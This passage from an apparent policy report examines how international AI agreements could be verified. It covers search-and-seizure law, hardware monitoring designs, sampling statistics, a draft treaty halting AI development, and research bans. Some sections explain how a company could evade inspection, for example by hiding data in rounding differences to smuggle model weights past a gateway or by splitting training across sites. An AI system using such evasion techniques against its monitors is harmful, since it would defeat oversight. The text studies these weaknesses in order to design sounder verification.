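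The claim about code is probably the weakest part of the case. The best-known decision in its favour, *Bernstein*, was about a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software, and the court later withdrew that decision. Judges distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. Since 1994 Congress has also required telephone companies to build networks that the police can tap, which means writing and installing code they might not want. The law does not require companies to decrypt messages when they do not hold the key, but Congress could leave that exception out of another law.

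### Testing the line between metrics and content

Lu advises legislators to collect objective measures of usage and avoid content. This rule is sensible for a monthly total of chip hours, but it is less clear how it applies to the continuous, detailed readings that strong monitoring would need. If software can identify a type of model from hardware measurements, those measurements already reveal something about the customer's work, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some readings might expose details of the data.

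In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a suspect's phone location records because they were comprehensive enough to reveal how he lived. It did so even though the phone company had collected the records for its own use. Records of a company's power use are much less intimate, so a court might well refuse to extend *Carpenter* to them. But the argument for applying the third-party doctrine is also weaker when the government orders a provider to gather readings that it had no business reason to collect.

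People also disagree about whether some information counts as content. Bernabei and colleagues want monitoring equipment on chips to collect only a limited set of facts, and give snapshots of a model's weights as an example. Those weights are the finished product and possibly the company's most valuable secret. Under Lu's approach, they would surely count as content.

Limiting reports to non-content information has a drawback, even where the line between the two is clear. Lu concedes that the easiest facts to measure may not be the ones most closely related to danger. As algorithms improve, those facts will become less closely related to danger, and officials will have more reason to ask for content. Lu hopes that privacy-preserving equipment will eventually let officials get their answers without asking for it.

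### Warrants for international inspectors

Most of the cases above involve police looking for evidence of a crime. A treaty inspection is more like a visit from a workplace safety inspector, for which American courts have looser rules. If the owner objects, the inspector generally needs a warrant, but can get one by showing that officials chose the site under a neutral plan. In a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing, inspectors may not need a warrant. Lu does not discuss these rules. Congress might try to extend the exception for closely regulated trades to large AI data centres, although in 2015 the Supreme Court declined to apply it to hotels.

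The best American precedent for an AI agreement is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The Convention lets international inspectors visit chemical plants, but a treaty cannot override the Constitution, so Congress had to say what happens when an owner refuses to let them in. Officials must first ask for consent, which the owner can withhold for any reason or none. The next step depends on the type of inspection:

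| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Where | A plant that must report to the government under the Act | Any site, declared or not, that another country suspects |
| Warrant needed if the owner refuses | Administrative | Criminal |
| What officials must show | The plant is subject to inspection and they selected it properly | Probable cause, with a specific description of the place and the things sought |

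Congress also tried to prevent misuse of inspections. An FBI agent must accompany the inspectors, but staff from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, so a chemical company need not fear a pollution fine after a treaty inspection. Other provisions protect the United States but weaken the treaty. Samples may not leave the country for analysis, and the President can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Critics warned that other governments would copy these exceptions. No country requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so the criminal warrant procedure was not tested in practice.

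An AI agreement could copy most of this. Inspectors would have little trouble at declared data centres, because owners would usually consent and registration would justify an administrative warrant if they refused. Undeclared compute would be much harder to inspect, because officials would need probable cause to believe that a particular building contained illegal chips, and the usual ways of finding a hidden cluster might themselves count as searches. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house where they suspected someone was growing marijuana under hot lamps. Sixteen H100s give off about 11 kilowatts of heat, so officials would be tempted to look for them with the same kind of camera.

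The standard for a warrant gives the case for early tracking some legal support. If a registry shows that sixteen chips left a university and never reached the buyer named on the form, an official has specific facts to put before a judge. If nobody recorded the chips, the official may have only a high electricity bill, which a potter's kiln could equally explain. The judge should then refuse the warrant, and the chips would stay hidden unless a frightened legislature lowered the standard for everyone.

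### Limits on search in the European Union and China

European law protects some records that American law does not. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, even though the records did not include content. The court has since allowed blanket retention mainly for limited periods during a serious threat to national security. European courts might therefore strike down a requirement to log every cloud customer's activity, but one that covered only the largest clusters would be more likely to survive.

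Companies get less protection from inspections. In 2015 the same court accepted that competition officials can inspect company offices unannounced and without a warrant, provided a court can review the inspection afterwards. The EU's AI Act also goes beyond measures of usage. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and the European Commission can ask the developer for access to the model and its source code.

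In China, the constitution protects homes and private correspondence, but courts cannot strike down laws that violate it. The police approve their own search warrants, and a 2017 law requires organisations to help the intelligence services. Access by foreign governments is much more restricted. Since 2021, organisations have needed government approval to give foreign law-enforcement agencies any data stored in China. Beijing could grant approval under a treaty, and it already admits chemical-weapons inspectors, but a Chinese cloud company could not cooperate with inspectors without that approval.

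The same promise to find undeclared chips would therefore work very differently in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. Chinese police could search thousands of offices in a week, while American officials would have to satisfy a judge for each building. Chinese officials might mistake the delay for evasion, and American officials would struggle to tell whether the Chinese searches were genuine. Chinese households would depend almost entirely on the search limits written into the agreement, while American households could still rely on the Fourth Amendment if the agreement had none.

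## Equipment that verifies computing without exposing its contents

Engineers have proposed several designs for the privacy-preserving equipment that Lu hopes for. The equipment is meant to give inspectors strong evidence about what a data centre computed while revealing almost nothing about its code, data or messages. In theory, the designs come fairly close to doing this at declared sites. But nobody has yet built and tested most of the equipment, and it would do little to help inspectors find hidden chips.

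### Shavit's design of 2023

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposed the directory of chip owners described earlier, also contains an influential design for catching undeclared training runs. It works roughly like this:

1. Each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can check later.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model.
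3. Inspectors examine a random selection of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's records.
4. They re-run short stretches of the recorded training to confirm that it really produces those weights.

A secret training run would leave snapshots that match no record. Inspectors would repeat only parts of the training because, as Harack points out, repeating all of it could cost as much as building the model. They would also have to tolerate small differences in the results, since AI chips do not always add numbers in the same order, which can change the rounding.

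This design depends on genuine snapshots from chips owned by the party suspected of cheating. Inspectors also need computers that both sides trust, because the training records contain the developer's data and weights. Much of the later work tries to solve these problems.

### Six ways to check AI work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts and describes six largely independent approaches to verification. It covers only computing work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, which leaves out private individuals and nearly all small businesses.

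| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip signs a record of what it ran | Someone may break or secretly weaken the security |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data that passes between chips | The strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors with recomputation | Sensors measure power use, and trusted chips check whether the declared jobs explain it | Estimates are imprecise |
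| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Those who know may be loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff within agreed limits | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on other countries' projects | Third countries cannot easily check the findings |

The sensors would check for undeclared work. If the declared jobs should have taken 20 hours but the chips were busy for 24, something else may have been running. Researchers have begun to test this idea. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites electrical recordings from Nvidia H200 chips, including episodes of training hidden in work declared as ordinary model use.

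Baker and colleagues think each approach, if fully developed, could verify an agreement alone. Combining them would make cheating much harder. If three independent approaches each had a 20% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. Real approaches would be less independent, since a government that planned to cheat would try to defeat them all at once.

The approaches also differ in whom they intrude on. A power meter reveals nothing about anyone's private life. Whistleblower programmes and interviews involve a developer's staff, who can be numerous. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Intelligence agencies may intercept messages, though advocates of early chip tracking hope to make such interception unnecessary.

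Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. They also warn that checks that rely on staff may weaken as AI takes over more of the work, leaving fewer people who know about a violation.

### One job from declaration to verdict

Suppose a company declares that a cluster will spend Tuesday answering customers' questions with a permitted model. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway device that would collect evidence about such a job for a secured facility to examine later. Baker and colleagues and Harack describe facilities of that kind. Together, the parts would work as follows:

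1. The company records which model it used, along with details such as random numbers and the grouping of requests, so that someone else can repeat the calculation.
2. All data entering or leaving the cluster passes through the gateway. For each block of data, the gateway computes a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the company keeps the data.
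3. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random. The company must produce the matching data, and it cannot substitute other data because the hash would be different.
4. Computers in the secured facility confirm the hash, put the recorded questions to the declared model and check that the same answers come out.
5. The computers then test whether the job followed the rules, for example by looking for the model on an approved list.
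6. The facility releases a single word, "pass" or "fail".

Both sides would guard the facility. The inspectors' side would supply and operate the computers, while the company's side would control the surrounding room, supervise the operators and check that nobody left with a storage device. Baker and colleagues suggest that the facility might also need a large metal enclosure to block radio signals.

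The gateway does not require either side to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the company a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so the company can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left. The gateway also overwrites spare fields in the data packets and releases packets on a fixed schedule, because a cheat could otherwise hide messages in the fields or the timing.

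| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | The hashes, when they arrived, and a verdict on each sampled job | Questions, answers, code and weights |
| The company | Which jobs the inspectors sampled, and everything they received | The details of any secret tests |
| People operating the facility | That a test ran, and its verdict | The contents of the job, if the security works |

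A pass-or-fail verdict contains at most one bit of information. If inspectors received 300 verdicts a day, they would need more than 70 million years to extract a one-terabyte model. One bit can still be damaging if inspectors choose the question. They could ask, for example, whether a cluster was working for the navy. The company could insist on seeing every test in advance, but Baker and colleagues note that this would make cheating easier. They suggest running the inspectors' tests inside an approved program that limits what the tests can do.

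The gateway is meant to stop a company from secretly getting the results of forbidden training out of the cluster, though it would not prevent the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues warn that if the facility tolerates small rounding differences when it repeats a job, a company can hide about a tenth of a bit in each token, the unit of text (often part of a word) that a model produces. A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

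Exact recomputation would close most of this gap, because any altered answer would fail the check. Cankaya and colleagues point to software released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2026 as evidence that a leading model can run in an exactly repeatable way without much slowdown. A company could still send information by faking hardware failures, but only about a thousand bits a day by the researchers' estimate.

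So far, this is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months from mostly ordinary parts, and they say specialists should then try to break it. The design assumes that the cluster has no other connection to the outside world, which inspectors would have to confirm by watching the building.

### How many checks are enough

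Sampling is what allows inspectors to leave most work unopened. Suppose a share *p* of the work is illicit and inspectors check *n* pieces of work at random. Each check misses the illicit work with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of catching at least one illicit piece is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the work is illicit, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding some of it.

| Number of checks | Chance of detection if 1% is illicit | Chance of detection if 0.1% is illicit |
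|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the total number of jobs, so 300 checks work as well for a billion jobs as for a million. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/*p* checks.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **The records are complete.** A job that never entered the records cannot turn up in the sample.
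- **The company cannot predict the sample.** Otherwise it would keep illicit work away from the jobs that inspectors were going to check.
- **Checks are independent.** If all 300 come from the same hour, they will miss a violation that took place the next day.
- **A check always recognises illicit work.** If it does so only half the time, the chance of detection in the main example falls from 95% to 78%.
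- **Honest work always passes.** If errors made 0.1% of honest jobs fail, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time.

False alarms are the most likely reason inspections would become intrusive again. At that error rate, a company audited daily would be falsely accused about every four days. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a pause in the cluster's work. Automatically repeating a failed test would help with random errors but not with a fault that recurs every time.

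The number of checks also depends on how small a violation inspectors need to catch. A thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 29 days. Those chips are 1% of a cluster of 100,000, so 300 checks would probably catch them if each check covered an equal amount of chip time. But they are 0.02% of a national stock of five million, so the same chance of catching them would take about 15,000 checks, or roughly 500 a day. Lower limits and growing stocks of chips require more checks, but inspectors would still check only a tiny fraction of all jobs.

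### Built-in features or add-on devices

A chip can report on its own work more precisely than any outside device. Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which can hide cloud customers' data from their provider. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot programme to run confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic. Ansari describes a proposal to count a chip's operations with 10,000 tiny security blocks scattered across it, which would add less than 1% to the area of an H100.

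Security is the main difficulty. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. A government would also have to trust chips that a rival country designed, even though no known method can prove that a complex chip contains no hidden back door. Manufacturers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

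Add-on devices avoid some of these problems. They can be simple and work with existing chips, and Harack suggests that rival governments could produce them together in older chip factories. But they have to infer what a chip is doing from the outside, so Baker and colleagues consider them most suitable when a small amount of undeclared computing would not be dangerous. Accurate monitoring might also require one device for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices.

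Whether chip production continues should affect which option governments develop first. If the world's computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip has a secure design, older chips will account for only 9% of it after two years. If an agreement freezes production instead, the older chips will remain in use and inspectors will have to rely on add-on devices. Governments that may want a sudden freeze should therefore develop the add-on devices first.

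### What has to start early

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart list six kinds of preparation that governments must begin before signing an agreement. The table lists the two versions of their proposed security processors separately because the lead times differ.

| Preparation | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Adding secure processors and sealed enclosures to existing chips | 1–3 years |
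| Making new chips with stronger security | 2–5 years, including the time to replace most of the stock |
| Making chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
| Building a data centre that rival governments trust | Possibly years of collaboration |
| Protecting model weights from theft by foreign states | Possibly many years |
| Tracking existing chips and moving them into fewer sites | No estimate, but should begin now |
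| Tracking the chip supply chain | No estimate, but should begin early |

Protecting weights is on the list because it could keep a dangerous model in a few data centres, where inspectors can monitor its use.

Harack is more optimistic about the timetable. Engineers might design, build and install add-on devices after several months of focused work, and a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year. Covering more of the world's computing would take one to three years of intense effort. The work would rely heavily on existing networking and cryptography. These estimates assume strong political support.

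Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are already usable, and power meters can roughly indicate large AI jobs. Counting operations on the chip, proving cryptographically how a developer trained a model, and enforcing limits in hardware all need more research. Developing and widely deploying them could take the eight years mentioned earlier. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments can easily regulate.

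The estimates differ partly because Ansari mostly considers features inside new chips, while Harack expects add-on devices to do much of the early verification. Each estimate could be right for the equipment it covers. Still, Harack's timetable leaves little time for failed tests. Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes and then attacks by expert hackers before anyone mass-produces the devices.

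Little money had gone into this work when Baker and colleagues wrote their paper. They cite $4.1 million in 2024 grants for flexible security devices, about the price of 137 H100s, and another $2–10 million expected for related hardware.

Harack argues for early investment by citing nuclear arms control, where engineers worked on verification for many years before governments relied on it in the INF Treaty. Some preparation costs very little. For example, governments can avoid putting AI data centres beside weapons laboratories, so they do not later have to choose between admitting foreign inspectors to a secret site and moving the chips.

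### If the equipment is not ready

Scher and Thiergart think physical access could often replace missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately. To find out what the chips were doing, they might need temporary access to the code for harmless jobs, so they could learn how those jobs appeared in power and network readings. They could then monitor the readings from similar but more sensitive jobs without seeing their code. But if a reading looked suspicious, they might ask to see the sensitive code too.

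Other crude measures sacrifice some computing performance rather than privacy. Inspectors could require companies to divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group but only a slow connection to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates needed to train a model across groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. Harack reports that they found such arrangements could make forbidden training about 100 times as expensive.

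The same slow connections would also hamper some permitted work. The bluntest option is to switch the chips off and check that they stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats this as the fallback for hardware that inspectors cannot reliably monitor. A shutdown reveals almost nothing about what a company was doing, but the company can no longer use its chips.

An agreement signed before the equipment is ready could therefore avoid most intrusion at declared sites if governments were willing to give up enough computing. They may not be, since the chips are expensive and valuable for medicine, business and defence. Better equipment would let companies keep using their chips without inspectors reading their code.

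### Chips outside the system

A gateway records only the cluster it is installed on. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared chips from their design. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known facilities than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten also expect finding hidden chips to be the first task to become unworkable as dangerous AI needs less computing. They note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to an owner but identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a government with legal powers should do better. Smaller sites would still be hard to find because satellites may miss them.

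Baker and colleagues reply that verification should also follow each chip from the factory to its destruction. Inspectors could check random samples of chips, and location checks like those proposed for exported chips could help. Chips could also require a regularly renewed digital licence to run at full speed. A hidden cluster would then become useless when its licences expired, without anyone having to search for it.

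Licensing, like the "start switch" described earlier, would give great power to whoever controlled it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a milder version in which a country licenses its own chips while inspectors watch the requests but cannot veto them. Neither version would help with old chips that lack the feature, so starting early matters here, as it does in tracking.

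### Spying through the equipment

Monitoring equipment could be used to steal information or sabotage a data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same simple, published designs, watch the devices being made and take a random sample apart. Companies could keep the devices off the internet and physically limit how much data they send. Ansari argues that the devices need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. Nuclear inspectors apply a similar standard.

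That standard works better for catching a company that alters a power meter than for protecting the company's secrets. A broken seal would alert inspectors in time to investigate, but a company that found a spying device after the device had sent out a model's weights could not undo the leak. The gateway's splitter protects secrets better because the company can see everything the inspectors receive.

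Governments could also openly change what the equipment does. The secured facility must be able to run new tests as the rules change, so the same computers that check for forbidden training could search customers' messages for political opinions and still report only "pass" or "fail". Published designs and joint approval would make it hard for one government to do this secretly to another. But they would not protect citizens if both governments agreed to the new test, or if one government ordered its own companies to run it on separate computers.

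The gateway design would make such an order more useful. Cankaya and colleagues assume companies will store the full content of the traffic, including users' requests, for as long as the agreement requires. Inspectors would never see most of it, but the company would hold an archive that domestic police could demand. The company could also no longer promise zero data retention, under which an AI provider does not store what users send or receive.

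Baker and colleagues would limit this danger by monitoring only large-scale computing. That would exempt a business that runs its own small server, but not the customers of a large AI company, whose messages pass through the data centres that inspectors most want to monitor. An agreement could protect these customers better by setting a short deadline for deleting the archive, banning its use for ordinary policing and requiring a court to approve new tests. But a short deadline would give inspectors less time to choose their samples and to recheck old records when they learned of a new way to cheat.

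## Draft agreements that would halt AI development

Equipment that hides data from inspectors protects privacy less if the agreement also restricts what people may research, teach or publish. The most detailed draft agreement for halting AI development restricts all three. Scher and colleagues, whose plan for finding existing chips was described earlier, wrote it in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that opposes building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task). They believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that nobody knows how to make it safe. Their agreement would halt progress until somebody knows how, which they think might take decades.

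A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement. The two governments would form an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. They would also appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates inspections and updates the detailed rules. Other countries could join the coalition, but only Council members could amend the agreement.

### The limits on training

The draft sets different rules for training runs of different sizes:

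| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Many existing models exceed the main limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, partly because developers have published many of them and cannot take them back. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

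The rules for medium-sized training runs are intrusive. Before starting one, a developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing and check that it used only methods on an approved list. The inspectors could not take any data away. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical software, but without one, an American hospital might need a Chinese official's written approval to train a model on its patients' records.

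### What sixteen chips can do

The draft also limits how many chips anyone can keep outside monitored facilities. Chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s must be in a registered facility if they share a site, have fast connections to each other or work together on one task. The limit determines how much training an owner could do without inspectors nearby.

If each H100 achieves 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the time that 16 of them need for 10²² FLOP is

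10²² ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days

The same calculation gives the times for other groups of chips:

| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Must register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | No |
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | No |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | Yes |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Yes |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need less time: 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and run at 50% of their peak speed. Under either set of assumptions, the owner of an unregistered group could break the reporting rule within weeks but would need years to train a banned new model.

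Improving an existing model would be easier. Sixteen chips could reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP in about six months, or two and a half months under the faster assumptions. Someone cheating on a small scale would therefore probably download a strong model and train it further.

Someone could also cheat by dividing the work among several sites. Ten groups of 16 chips could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months if they lost no time exchanging data. This would be illegal because the groups were working together, but an inspector who visited only one of them would see nothing wrong. The draft tries to prevent this by banning research on training AI across multiple sites.

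### Hobbyists and universities

The limits would affect almost no hobbyists. Few individuals own even one H100, and someone who did would have to run it for more than nine months to reach the reporting threshold.

Universities are closer to the registration limit. A laboratory with two servers of eight H100s each would not have to register them, but a third server in the same building would put it over the limit. The authorities would then usually move the chips to a larger facility, where the laboratory could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome, because many researchers already rent chips in the cloud. Their view is reasonable for most work, but some laboratories buy their own servers to keep confidential data in the building.

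The reporting threshold would probably affect more academics than the limit on chips would. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 hours of H100 time. A doctoral student who rented 64 H100s for four and a half days would cross the threshold and have to submit code and data for approval, even without owning any AI chips.

Both numbers could fall. Scher and colleagues say the limit on unregistered chips might have to drop to eight, which would bring the laboratory with two servers under the rules. The head of the technical body could make such a change immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

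The registration deadline could cause more trouble than the limits. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every group of more than 16 chips and move it to a monitored facility if necessary. But according to the draft's appendix, finding and registering the groups of 16 to 100 chips would take up to two years. Governments would therefore have to search much more aggressively than that estimate implies, or break the agreement. This is a good argument for early tracking. Scher and colleagues want authorities to be monitoring groups of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement begins, but extending that to smaller groups would help most with the deadline.

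### Inspections and military force

A country that suspected a secret project could ask for a challenge inspection, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The inspections would need the agreement of the whole Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The Convention is stricter, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. The veto would protect Americans from unwelcome searches, but each government would have to rely on its spies to check the other. The draft therefore provides for separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts and offers asylum to whistleblowers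 and their families.

Countries outside the agreement would have fewer protections. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making them. If there were "credible evidence" that a country was trying to build superintelligence, any member could respond with sabotage, seizure of chips or, as a last resort, military strikes. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to have this aim, so a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's could in principle justify an attack.

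The attacker would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat was over. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but its decisions need consensus, so the United States and China could probably each block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues base the right to attack on Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to self-defence after an armed attack. A country that never signed the agreement would probably regard a strike on its data centres as an act of war.

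A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. This requirement is meant to stop a country from building up its industry as a member and then leaving to race ahead. It would be hard to enforce against the United States or China, for the same reason that nobody could have imposed Iraqi-style inspections on them.

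### The ban on research

The draft restricts research as well as training because better algorithms would gradually make the limits on chips useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an unregistered group of 16 chips would be as dangerous after two years as 144 are today. To keep the original level of protection, governments would have to lower the limit to five chips after one year and to fewer than two after two years, and eventually consider restricting home computers.

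Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A similar discovery could undermine the agreement before officials had time to change the limits.

The restrictions cover four areas:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, or to train it with much less computing
- methods for training AI across scattered sites or for evading the limits
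- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal unless it also made AI more capable in general. The technical body would classify each restricted topic as "controlled", meaning that officials monitor the work, or "banned". Governments would have to stop all banned research in their territory and could not fund, teach or publish it.

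Applications would be hard to separate from general methods. A technique that lets a hospital train a scanner on fewer images might also let a developer train a chatbot on less text. Researchers often do not know in advance how widely a method will apply, so cautious researchers would also avoid some research that is allowed.

To enforce the ban, each country would need an agency that kept in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government in the room. They could also monitor where those people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

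How many people this would affect depends on what counts as a nearby field. Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to developing the most advanced AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
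| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

Scher and colleagues expect to need to watch only thousands or tens of thousands of people. This would be far less intrusive for the public than inspecting home computers, but much more intrusive for the people being watched. It might also fail to detect the relevant research, since they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary hardware.

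### Why the research ban reaches speech

A chip registry records where each chip is, so an owner can comply without telling officials what he thinks or whom he works with, and can usually keep using the chip. A research ban applies to ideas, however little compute the research uses. A student who tested a better training method on one rented chip would be far below the reporting threshold but could still be doing banned research. To catch her, officials would have to monitor what she wrote and whom she worked with.

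This would raise much harder First Amendment questions than the reports on chip use discussed earlier. U.S. courts apply their strictest test to most laws that restrict speech because of its content, and they are especially suspicious of orders that block publication in advance. Keeping lists of researchers and monitoring their jobs could also burden freedom of association.

The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if that person is a private citizen with no access to classified documents. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law was constitutional.

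AI research would be harder to keep secret than nuclear weapons research. Governments controlled most nuclear work from the start, whereas AI researchers have published their methods for decades and millions of people use them. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They also point to gentler precedents. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid some dangerous genetic experiments, and in the 1990s an international programme paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

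Paying researchers to change fields would be much less intrusive than interrogating them. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests this for the hundreds or thousands of people who do most of the work on algorithms. Paying a group that small would probably be affordable, but it would not stop people determined to build superintelligence. The draft would rely on penalties to stop them, and Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

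### What better tracking could replace

If governments had a nearly complete chip registry before the agreement began, they could do without some of its provisions but not others.

| Provision | Would good tracking reduce the need for it? |
|---|---|
| Sting operations, black-market monitoring and payments for unregistered chips | Yes |
| Moving small groups of chips into larger facilities | Yes, once secure remote monitoring exists |
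| Challenge inspections and spying | Partly, because a government could falsify its own registry |
| Force against outside countries | Partly, because they might make their own chips |
| Checks on how registered chips are used | No |
| Review of code and data for medium-sized runs | No |
| Restrictions on research and monitoring of researchers | No |

Scher and colleagues would move small groups of chips because today's chips are not secure enough for remote monitoring. They think that once stronger security features exist, engineers could add them to existing chips in one or two years if officials already knew where the chips were. A university could then keep its servers.

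Tracking would help researchers the least, though they face the most personal monitoring in the draft. At best, it would reduce the number of hidden chips that could run a new algorithm, which would give officials more time to respond.

The draft also omits monitoring of what people ask AI systems to do, which an agreement would now need. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because they thought existing AI was probably not capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading developers. If an agreement restricted only human researchers, anyone could still ask an AI for a better training method. A chip registry cannot help detect such requests.

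### Dismantling the supply chain

Governments could avoid monitoring how people use AI chips by getting rid of the chips. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued for this in the essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026). Governments would close the factories that make advanced AI chips, compensate the companies, and buy back chips from their owners, perhaps for much more than the chips were worth. The United States and China would have to agree to this and check each other's compliance.

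Krueger was responding to a documentary that presented a choice between government surveillance and letting terrorists use AI to make biological weapons. He thinks removing the hardware avoids both. If governments wait, he expects them either to gradually adopt mass surveillance as dangerous AI gets cheaper or to panic after a disaster and start bombing data centres. After the US midterm elections, Krueger (2026) argued in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that voters wanted a pause on AI itself and that targeting the chips was the way to get one.

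Dismantling would be an extreme version of "Plan S", a shutdown of advanced AI development. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) compares Plan S with its preferred Plan A, under which development continues slowly until 2040. A shutdown could leave existing AI running in monitored data centres, as the MIRI draft would. If governments also removed the chips, inspectors would have no training code to review and no private messages to worry about.

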